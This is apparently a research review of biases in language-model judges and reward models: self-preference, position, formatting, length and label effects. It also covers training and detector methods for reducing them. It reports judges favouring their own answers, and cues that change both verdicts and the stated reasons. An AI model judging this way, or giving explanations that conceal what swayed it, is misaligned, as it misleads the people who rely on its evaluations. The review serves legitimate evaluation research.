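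Capability predicts little of a model's self-preference. Thirteen of the 20 models could pick the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time. Of these, six had self-preference scores above +0.08, four scored below −0.08 and three fell in between. Across all 20, self-preference and this measure of ability correlate at only about 0.17, although the paper's introduction links stronger models with more self-preference. The paper calls the six capable models that favour themselves "Machiavellian judges". The name suggests strategy, but the experiment measured only which answers the models chose.

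The equal scores are only approximate. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 points about half the time. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their grouping matched the automatic one on 79.8% of pairs, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult. When a strong and a weak model receive the same noisy score, the strong model's answer is more likely to be the better one. This would make strong models seem to favour themselves, although it can't explain Claude's negative score.

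Style is a more serious problem. A judge that likes bullet points and also writes them would get a high score even if it had no preference for its own work. Subtracting the second rate corrects for judges that are inconsistent across orders, and Yang and colleagues say it also removes preferences for style and length. But it would not remove this preference for style, because a judge's own answers share a style and the designated answers, which come from many models, do not. Separating a preference for a style from a preference for one's own work would require knowing how other judges rate the same answers, which is how Awuni and colleagues measured preference for a judge's own model family.

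The paper's breakdown by type of task is also unreliable. In it, a reasoning version of Qwen3 scores between 0.34 and 0.54 for self-preference on the three largest types, which make up 86% of the questions, but only 0.124 overall. Even the lowest possible score on the remaining questions could not bring the average down that far.

### Self-preference without a written style

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removes differences in writing style by having models choose from a fixed list of 200 story ingredients, which are sentences describing an event, character, setting or style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 ingredients. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities, without knowing which model had made each one.

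The models' selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. In the raw scores, seven judges rated their own selections higher than others', with GPT-5.5 giving its own 0.86 points more and Claude Opus 4.7 giving its own 0.51 more. Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 lower. But the models that gave their own selections high scores mostly received high scores from other judges too.

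The researchers then fitted a regression that accounts for how severe each judge is and how good each model's selections are. Across all ten judges, estimated self-preference was 0.18 points. Two judges had given nearly the same score to everything, and without them the estimate fell to 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. The researchers also found no significant effect on average when they kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them.

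This is good evidence that a judge doesn't necessarily favour its own choices when it can't see its own writing. It doesn't show whether judges favour their own prose, which Awuni and colleagues' results suggest they do.

### When a judge is right to prefer itself

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) argues that some self-preference is correct. Suppose a judge answers 90% of questions correctly, a rival answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Only the judge is right on 36% of questions, and only the rival is right on 6%. If the judge assessed these questions perfectly, it would choose its own answer 86% of the time. Calling that rate a bias would penalise the model for being good at the task. Chen and colleagues compared each judge with a panel of other models to address the same problem.

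When a task has checkable answers, researchers can test how often a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong and the other model's is right. On two benchmarks, one of them a set of programming problems, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own wrong answer in 68% and 78% of these cases, and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 44% and 52%. Guessing would give 50%. Size does not have a consistent effect, since Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answer in 44% of these cases on one benchmark and 82% on the other.

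A judge can therefore be right most of the time when it prefers itself and still be unreliable when its own answer is the worse one. If the judge in the example recognises all its correct answers but also picks its own wrong ones 68% of the time, its overall rate of choosing itself rises only from 86% to 95%, and nearly all of those choices are correct.

The judge may make even these mistakes because it misread the task both when answering and when judging, rather than because it favors its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tests for this by also recording a judge's verdicts when other models wrote all the answers. When the judge is used to rank models, though, these mistakes distort the ranking in the same way whatever their cause.

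### Labels and other rules in the prompt

Telling a judge who produced something has a clearer effect. In its second experiment, the label study matched selections that a judge had scored almost equally when their source was hidden. The judge then scored each selection twice more, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled as another language model's. The "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points on the 7-point scale compared with the "other" label. The actual source had no significant effect (0.02 points).

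All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six raised the score for "own" and lowered it for "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the score for "own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered the score for "other". The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so its effect is not just general leniency.

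In an ordinary comparison, the judge does not see the source, so the label effect would not arise. It could arise when a developer asks a model to review and improve its own draft, because the prompt then identifies the draft as the model's own.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) extends this to labels about the type of author and to the judge's explanations. Judges compared a summary from a language model with one from older software that extracts sentences. The researchers showed the true labels, swapped them, or added a badge that looked credible but carried no information. These cues changed both the verdicts and the reasons the judges gave. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a judge's explanation to reveal that a label influenced the judge.

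A judge's verdict on one rule can also change when it has other rules to check, which is a bias because those rules should not affect whether a reply breaks this one. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an AI's reply broke a rule, first with that rule alone and then as part of a longer set. In one example, the reply said that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and did not suggest asking a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when given the whole set of rules OpenAI publishes for its models. Every model tested became more inconsistent as the number of rules grew, almost always because it became more lenient.

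### How far better prompts reduce these biases

Changing the prompt helps with some biases, but no prompt in these studies removes all of them. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on maths answers, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, including some where it could solve the problem itself. Asking it to reason step by step reduced these errors to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced them to 3. Three worked examples of good judging raised its consistency on near-identical pairs from 65% to 77.5%, though the researchers warned that the examples might introduce new biases.

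Soumik found that step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Combining reasoning with separate scores for five criteria and both answer orders raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its preference for markdown was then 0.73, slightly above the original 0.68. A developer who tracked only agreement with people would have missed the remaining style bias.

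Reasoning helps less with other biases. Liao and colleagues found that asking for structured reasoning did not reliably make judges consistent across sets of rules, and Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes slightly raised self-preference. Yang's team had more success making the judge choose a winner on each of five qualities and then taking the majority, which reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that had a lot of it. *Auditing the Judge* corrects verdicts afterwards by estimating each feature's effect and subtracting it. According to EconoTimes, this corrected only about 31.8% of the verdicts that presentation had changed.

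### Sizes and directions

Many of these judges were a year or more old when the studies appeared. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and most of the other models in the studies of formatting, length and equal-quality answers date from 2024 or 2025. The label study used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 from April 2026, and Claude Haiku 5.5 is newer. Developers have since released stronger models, which may have different biases. The bias sizes below are on different scales, so they can't be ranked.

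| Bias | Direction | Size | Judges tested | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, near-identical answers | Mostly first place | Same verdict in both orders on 24% to 65% of pairs | Claude-v1, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Zheng and colleagues, 2023 |
| Position, answers with equal scores | Not reported | Same winner in both orders on roughly 48% to 87% of pairs | 13 capable models, 2024–25 | Estimated from Yang and colleagues, 2026 |
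| Formatting | Towards markdown | +0.10 to +0.76 | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Claude Sonnet 4, two Gemini 2.5 models | Soumik, 2026 |
| Rewriting as a list | Not reported | 28.6% of verdicts reversed on average, 39.4% for GPT-4o | GPT-4o and others | *Auditing the Judge*, 2026 |
| Length | Longer in three judges, near zero or shorter in two | −0.12 to +0.44 | Same five as for formatting | Soumik, 2026 |
| Self-preference, written answers | Own answers in eight models, others' in nine | −0.23 to +0.31 | 20 models, mostly 2024–25 | Yang and colleagues, 2026 |
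| Self-preference, no written style | None detected | 0.003 points out of 7 | Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Label study, 2026 |
| "Own" label compared with "other" | Towards "own" | +0.43 points out of 7 | Those eight and two more | Label study, 2026 |
| Number of rules in the prompt | More lenient with more rules | Grows with the number of rules | Claude Haiku 5.5 and others | Liao and colleagues, 2026 |

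## Can training remove a judge's bias when it aims at that bias?

Training can remove much of a judge's bias if it directly penalises the wrong verdicts that the bias causes. In the experiments below, such training cut the rate of biased verdicts by a third to two thirds. The strong reading of the claim, that training can't remove judge bias, is therefore mostly wrong. But some bias always remained, and several trained judges seem to have picked up the opposite bias.

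Ordinary preference training rarely trains a model on verdicts, because its data compare replies written for users. Targeted training gives the model a question and two answers, and rewards it for picking the better one. The developer must already know which answer is better, for example because only one of them solves the maths problem. The developer then changes something that should not count, such as the order of the answers or the length of the worse one. The right verdict stays the same, so a judge that relies on the changed feature loses reward.

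### Twelve injected biases

Researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology built JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, from pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. They injected one bias at a time.

| Biases | Change to the pair |
|---|---|
| Length, authority, formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment, concreteness | Gemini 2.0 Flash adds the feature to the worse answer and removes it from the better one |
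| Bandwagon | A sentence says that 90% of people prefer the worse answer |
| Superficial reflection | "Wait, wait, wait" and a promise to think about it appear just before the worse answer |
| Position | The worse answer moves to first place |
| Gender, race | The better answer opens with a statement of identity, such as "I am a woman" |

Gemini 2.5 Pro then rejudged the pairs with rewritten answers or added identities, and the researchers dropped those where it disagreed with the original human label. This left 4,504 test cases across the 12 biases. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that the better answer was still better in 97.

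The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

bias sensitivity rate = verdicts that were right before the injection and wrong after it / verdicts that were right before it.

GPT-3.5-Turbo had a rate of 35.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 10.2%, the lowest of the 11 LLM judges. Seven reward models ranged from 11.4% to 26.6% on the nine biases that apply to them. Four of the 11 judges were trained specifically for judging, and their rates ranged from 23.9% to 42.4%, all higher than the 22.2% of Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model. Training a model to judge evidently doesn't protect it from bias by itself, though these judges also started from different models.

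The rate ignores verdicts that the injection corrects, so it exaggerates the harm to strong judges. Claude lost 384 correct verdicts but gained 291, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 1,087 and gained 118, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%. Part of Claude's 10.2% is therefore probably noise or a reaction to rewriting in general.

### What each part of the training contributed

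For training, the researchers had GPT-4o write new answers that were plausible but subtly wrong and that prominently displayed one of the biasing features. They produced the order and context biases by editing the prompt, as in the benchmark. The final mixture had one bias-aware pair for every four ordinary ones.

Training started from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B. A short supervised stage taught it to imitate GPT-4o's written reasoning on 100 examples per bias. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a penalty of 0.5 for a badly formatted one.

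| Training | Bias sensitivity rate | Accuracy before injection | Accuracy after injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Supervised start only | 26.4% | 72.8% | 60.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 12.7% | 71.7% | 76.5% |
| Both, without bias-aware data | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Both | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |

Reinforcement learning produced most of the reduction in bias, but it needed the bias-aware pairs to do so. Without them, the same two stages left a rate of 20.7%, almost double that of the full method. Both versions started from the same model, so this is good evidence that the pairs caused the difference. The supervised stage used too few examples to show how much supervised training could reduce bias on a larger scale.

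After training with the full method, about one in nine correct verdicts still flipped, roughly the same rate as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had none of this training. Reward models improved just as much. The rate for one built on the same Qwen model fell from 33.3% to 14.4% when the researchers added the bias-aware data, and to 12.2% when they also changed the loss function to compare each good answer with several bad ones at once.

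### Rewarding verdicts that hold in both orders

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) aimed at position bias in particular. They trained Llama models on 22,000 pairs of answers that needed no human raters. For maths problems, the worse answer was one with the wrong result. For chat requests, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, so the worse answer was fluent but answered the wrong question.

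Their strictest reward is 1 only if the judge picks the better answer in both presentation orders. They tested the 8-billion-parameter judges on questions with checkable answers, such as maths, science and programming problems.

| Judge | Right in the first order | Right in both orders | Verdict changes with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.7% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Trained on each pair in one random order | 58.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
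| Trained on each pair in both orders | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Same, with reward only if right in both | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Showing the judge both orders added almost nothing here, while the stricter reward cut the reversals by a further eight points. The earlier example of a judge with a quality gap of 0.4 and a position offset of 0.85 suggests why. If each verdict is rewarded separately, removing the offset raises the average reward only from 0.58 to 0.60. If the judge has to be right in both orders, its chance of a reward rises from 0.78 × 0.39 = 0.30 with the offset to 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 without it. The stricter reward therefore creates a much stronger incentive to shrink the offset.

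The stricter reward did not make the judge more accurate when it saw each pair in only one order. The judge became consistently right on some pairs where it had previously reversed its verdict, but the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders also rose by at least three percentage points. A larger judge with 70 billion parameters, trained on both orders without the stricter reward, still changed its verdict on 21.9% of pairs when the order was swapped.

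On JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs, training may have over-corrected the bias. The untrained judge was right on 67.4% of pairs in one order and 42.3% in the other. After training with the stricter reward, it was right on 52.3% and 64.6%, respectively. Since the pairs were the same, the judge had apparently switched from favouring one position to favouring the other. Training on one random order produced a similar switch, but training on both orders did not, so the stricter reward may not be the cause.

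Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge to score each answer separately, which rules out a bias towards the answer shown first or second. The 8-billion-parameter version scored the better answer higher on 53.8% of pairs and gave both answers the same score on 9.4%. At this size, scoring answers separately worked better than comparing them with a judge trained to resist the bias.

### Counterexamples and an outside detector

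An earlier attempt changed only the training data. For *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) collected 8,504 pairs in which the worse answer looks better. In some pairs, the worse answer was a strong model's reply to a similar but different question. In the rest, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote it with a deliberate fault, such as a factual error or a missing part. The team discarded pairs that two weaker judges both got right, since these were too easy to be useful for training.

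The test set had 80 handmade cases covering six biases, each judged with the two answers in both orders. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 51.2%. Training it to judge on 268,000 ordinary preference examples raised this to 66.3%, and adding the counterexamples raised it to 85.0%. Training on the ordinary examples alone made one bias worse. When a user asks for a summary but forgets to attach the text, the good answer asks for the text and the bad one invents a summary. There were only 13 such cases, and accuracy on them fell from 61.5% to 34.6% with the ordinary examples but rose to 92.3% once the counterexamples were added.

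Training a judge on preference data can reduce its bias. The average share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 64.9% to 79.5% with the ordinary data and to 89.0% with the counterexamples. Park and colleagues had included both orders of every pair in the training data, but leaving out the swapped copies made little difference to this figure on two of three benchmarks. Much of the improvement probably came from better judgment of the content, so a preference for one position changed fewer verdicts.

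When the Harbin researchers trained a reward model on the OffsetBias data, its bias sensitivity rate fell only from 33.3% to 29.6%. With their own data and the same loss function, the rate was 14.4%, but their data had an advantage because it targeted the same 12 biases as the test.

Commercial judges are often closed, so their users can't retrain them. Yang, Bao and colleagues instead trained a separate model to check the judge's work (*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, NeurIPS 2025). Their Reasoning-based Bias Detector reads the question, the answers and the verdict, writes an analysis and decides whether the verdict is biased. If it is, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or reaches a limit.

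They trained the detector on 1,670 analyses of length, position, bandwagon and sentiment bias, written by a stronger reasoning model. With an 8-billion-parameter detector, the average accuracy of eight judges rose by 37.2 points on the length test and by 8.5 to 9.9 points on the sentiment and bandwagon tests. On the position test, the share of pairs that a judge got right in both orders rose by 7.2 points.

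The length test was extreme, with a bare number as the right answer and a worked solution of about 139 tokens as the wrong one. On two outside benchmarks, the same detector raised average accuracy by only one to two points, while a 14-billion-parameter detector raised it by about five to eleven. Since the detector compares the answers itself, some of this gain may come from a second opinion on their quality rather than from correcting bias.

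### Biases that were not in the training data

The Harbin experiment can't show whether resistance extends to biases left out of training, because training covered all 12 biases in the test. Two studies from 2026 tested this directly, with mixed results.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on two-option exam questions, each with a made-up claim about which option most people choose. They tested it on other subjects and biases, always with a cue pointing to the wrong option, and counted how often the model kept the answer it gave without the cue.

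| Cue | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion (in training) | 63.6% | 80.0% |
| Irrelevant information | 40.6% | 79.7% |
| Claim of authority | 68.5% | 72.9% |

Position bias did not improve. Before training, the model was right on 93.2% of questions when the right option came first and 47.7% when it came second. Afterwards, the figures were 90.4% and 40.9%. Resistance to one misleading statement seems to carry over to other misleading statements, but not to the order of the options. These were exam questions, so it is unknown whether the same holds when models judge open-ended answers.

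In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter detector with three newer judges, Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, on three biases that were not part of its training. The detector raised all three judges' accuracy on the fake-citation test, by 2 to 11 points. But across the three judges' tests on confident wording and formatting, it lowered accuracy slightly in five of the six cases and left it unchanged in the other.

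The detector also made all three judges less consistent about position, even though it had been trained on that bias. The share of pairs on which Gemma gave the same verdict in both orders fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. The detector learned from the mistakes of older judges, and feedback from a small model may do more harm than good to a stronger judge.

### Learning the opposite bias

Most of these data sets always attach the tempting feature to the worse answer, so a judge can learn to treat the feature as a sign of a bad answer when it should ignore the feature.

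Suppose a judge rates the better answer 0.4 higher on quality and adds a weight w, in log-odds, to whichever answer contains a citation. The table shows how often the judge picks the better answer.

| Weight on the citation | Citation always in the worse answer | Citation in the worse answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (favours it) | 35% | 58% |
| 0 (ignores it) | 60% | 60% |
| −1 (penalises it) | 80% | 58% |

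The judge gets the most reward by penalising citations when the training data is one-sided, and by ignoring them when the data is balanced. But ignoring them adds little reward, so even balanced data provides only a weak training signal against the bias.

When Wang and colleagues trained a model only on majority claims that were false, it kept its answer 84.2% of the time when the claim was false, up from 63.6%. But when the claim was true, this rate fell from 90.4% to 71.2%, because the model had learned to distrust the majority even when the majority was right. For their main method, they therefore made the claim true half the time. On these balanced data, a reward for accuracy alone had almost no effect, so they added a penalty for following a false claim and another for rejecting a true one. The resulting model kept its answer 80.0% of the time when the claim was false and 89.7% when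 it was true.

The Harbin results show signs of the same problem. A judge that ignored the injected features should be about equally accurate with and without them. The fully trained judge was right 72.1% of the time without them and 77.4% with them, and the two reward models trained with the bias-aware data and the new loss function gained 5 to 6.5 points. The researchers do not interpret this as over-correction. The injected versions may also be easier, because the researchers kept only rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people. But the judge trained without bias-aware data lost 8 points on the same cases. A direct test would put the citation, the confident tone or the extra length in the better answer.

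Yang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their detector. A version trained to output only "biased" or "not biased" did well on the original test, but got every case wrong on a test where the longer answer was always correct. It had apparently learned to label verdicts for the longer answer as biased. The version that wrote an analysis first remained accurate.

Adding Park and colleagues' counterexamples to a reward model's training data raised its accuracy on cases testing for length bias from 41.2% to 82.4%. But on a dozen cases where the wrong answer repeats a familiar fact or saying, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 58.3%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and they advise against using their data alone.

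A correction can also look right in a judge's scores but overcorrect a model trained on them. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a critic (a model that scores answers) gave longer answers lower scores even when they were equally correct. Training on the uncorrected scores shortened a model's answers by 35%. With three increasingly strong corrections for length, answer length changed by −4%, +13% and, with the full correction, +34%. After the full correction, scores still fell with length among correct answers and rose with length among incorrect ones.

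Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend testing any correction on the answers a model writes after training with it. They prove that such a test can distinguish a removed bias from one that has moved, if it also tracks other features, such as confidence and sycophancy.

### Accuracy and the source of the labels

Bias-aware data somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary judging. In the Harbin experiment, adding one bias-aware pair for every four ordinary ones lowered agreement with the correct labels on JudgeBench from 53.4% to 49.7%, which was still above the untrained model's 37.1%. Using equal numbers of both kinds lowered agreement from 79.7% to 75.2% on RewardBench and from 60.7% to 53.2% on the RMB benchmark, without further reducing the bias sensitivity rate.

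Models trained with a corrected reward need not lose accuracy. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), training with a reward model corrected for length did not lower the language model's scores on reasoning and knowledge. The length penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment did lower a model's score on factual questions, by 15 points. That penalty subtracts from the reward for every token, whereas the other correction changes what the reward model learns.

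The labels in the Harbin experiment may also be a weakness, because they relied on GPT-4o, which is a biased judge. GPT-4o wrote the bad answers, checked that they were worse and supplied the reasoning for the supervised stage. The researchers repeated the check with a large Qwen model, which agreed with GPT-4o on 83.7% of cases. They conclude that the choice of checker matters little, but two models can share a bias. Their human check is more reassuring, because people confirmed the intended order of quality in 96 of 100 training pairs. The researchers also told GPT-4o to put an error in each bad answer, so the labels depended less on its preferences than ordinary verdicts would.

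Training a judge on a model's labels can also make it prefer that model's style. Park and colleagues suspect that many judges favour long answers because GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers in the judges' training data. In Park and colleagues' own data, GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected answers, which might train a judge to penalise GPT-4's style.

Answer keys avoid these problems, but they exist mainly for maths, code and exam questions.

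### Corrections that leave the judge unchanged

Developers can also reduce bias without training. Judging each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results cancels a constant preference for the first or second position. This requires twice as many judgments and doesn't reduce length or style bias.

A warning in the prompt can help with those. Yin and colleagues told their three judges which bias to watch for, and Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on pairs with fake citations rose from 78.8% to 90.6%. In another version, the judge gave a verdict, criticised it for the named bias and then decided again. This improved results for 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, and usually did better than the trained detector. However, the wrong answer always had the citation, the confident tone or the formatting, so a judge that had become too suspicious of these features would also score well.

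Calibration against human labels estimates how much more a feature sways the judge than it sways people, and subtracts the difference. Suppose that, on pairs of equal quality, a judge picks the longer answer 65% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. Those rates are log-odds of 0.62 and 0.20, so the correction subtracts 0.42 from the judge's log-odds of picking the longer answer. The corrected judge picks the longer answer 55% of the time, so it still favours length as much as people do.
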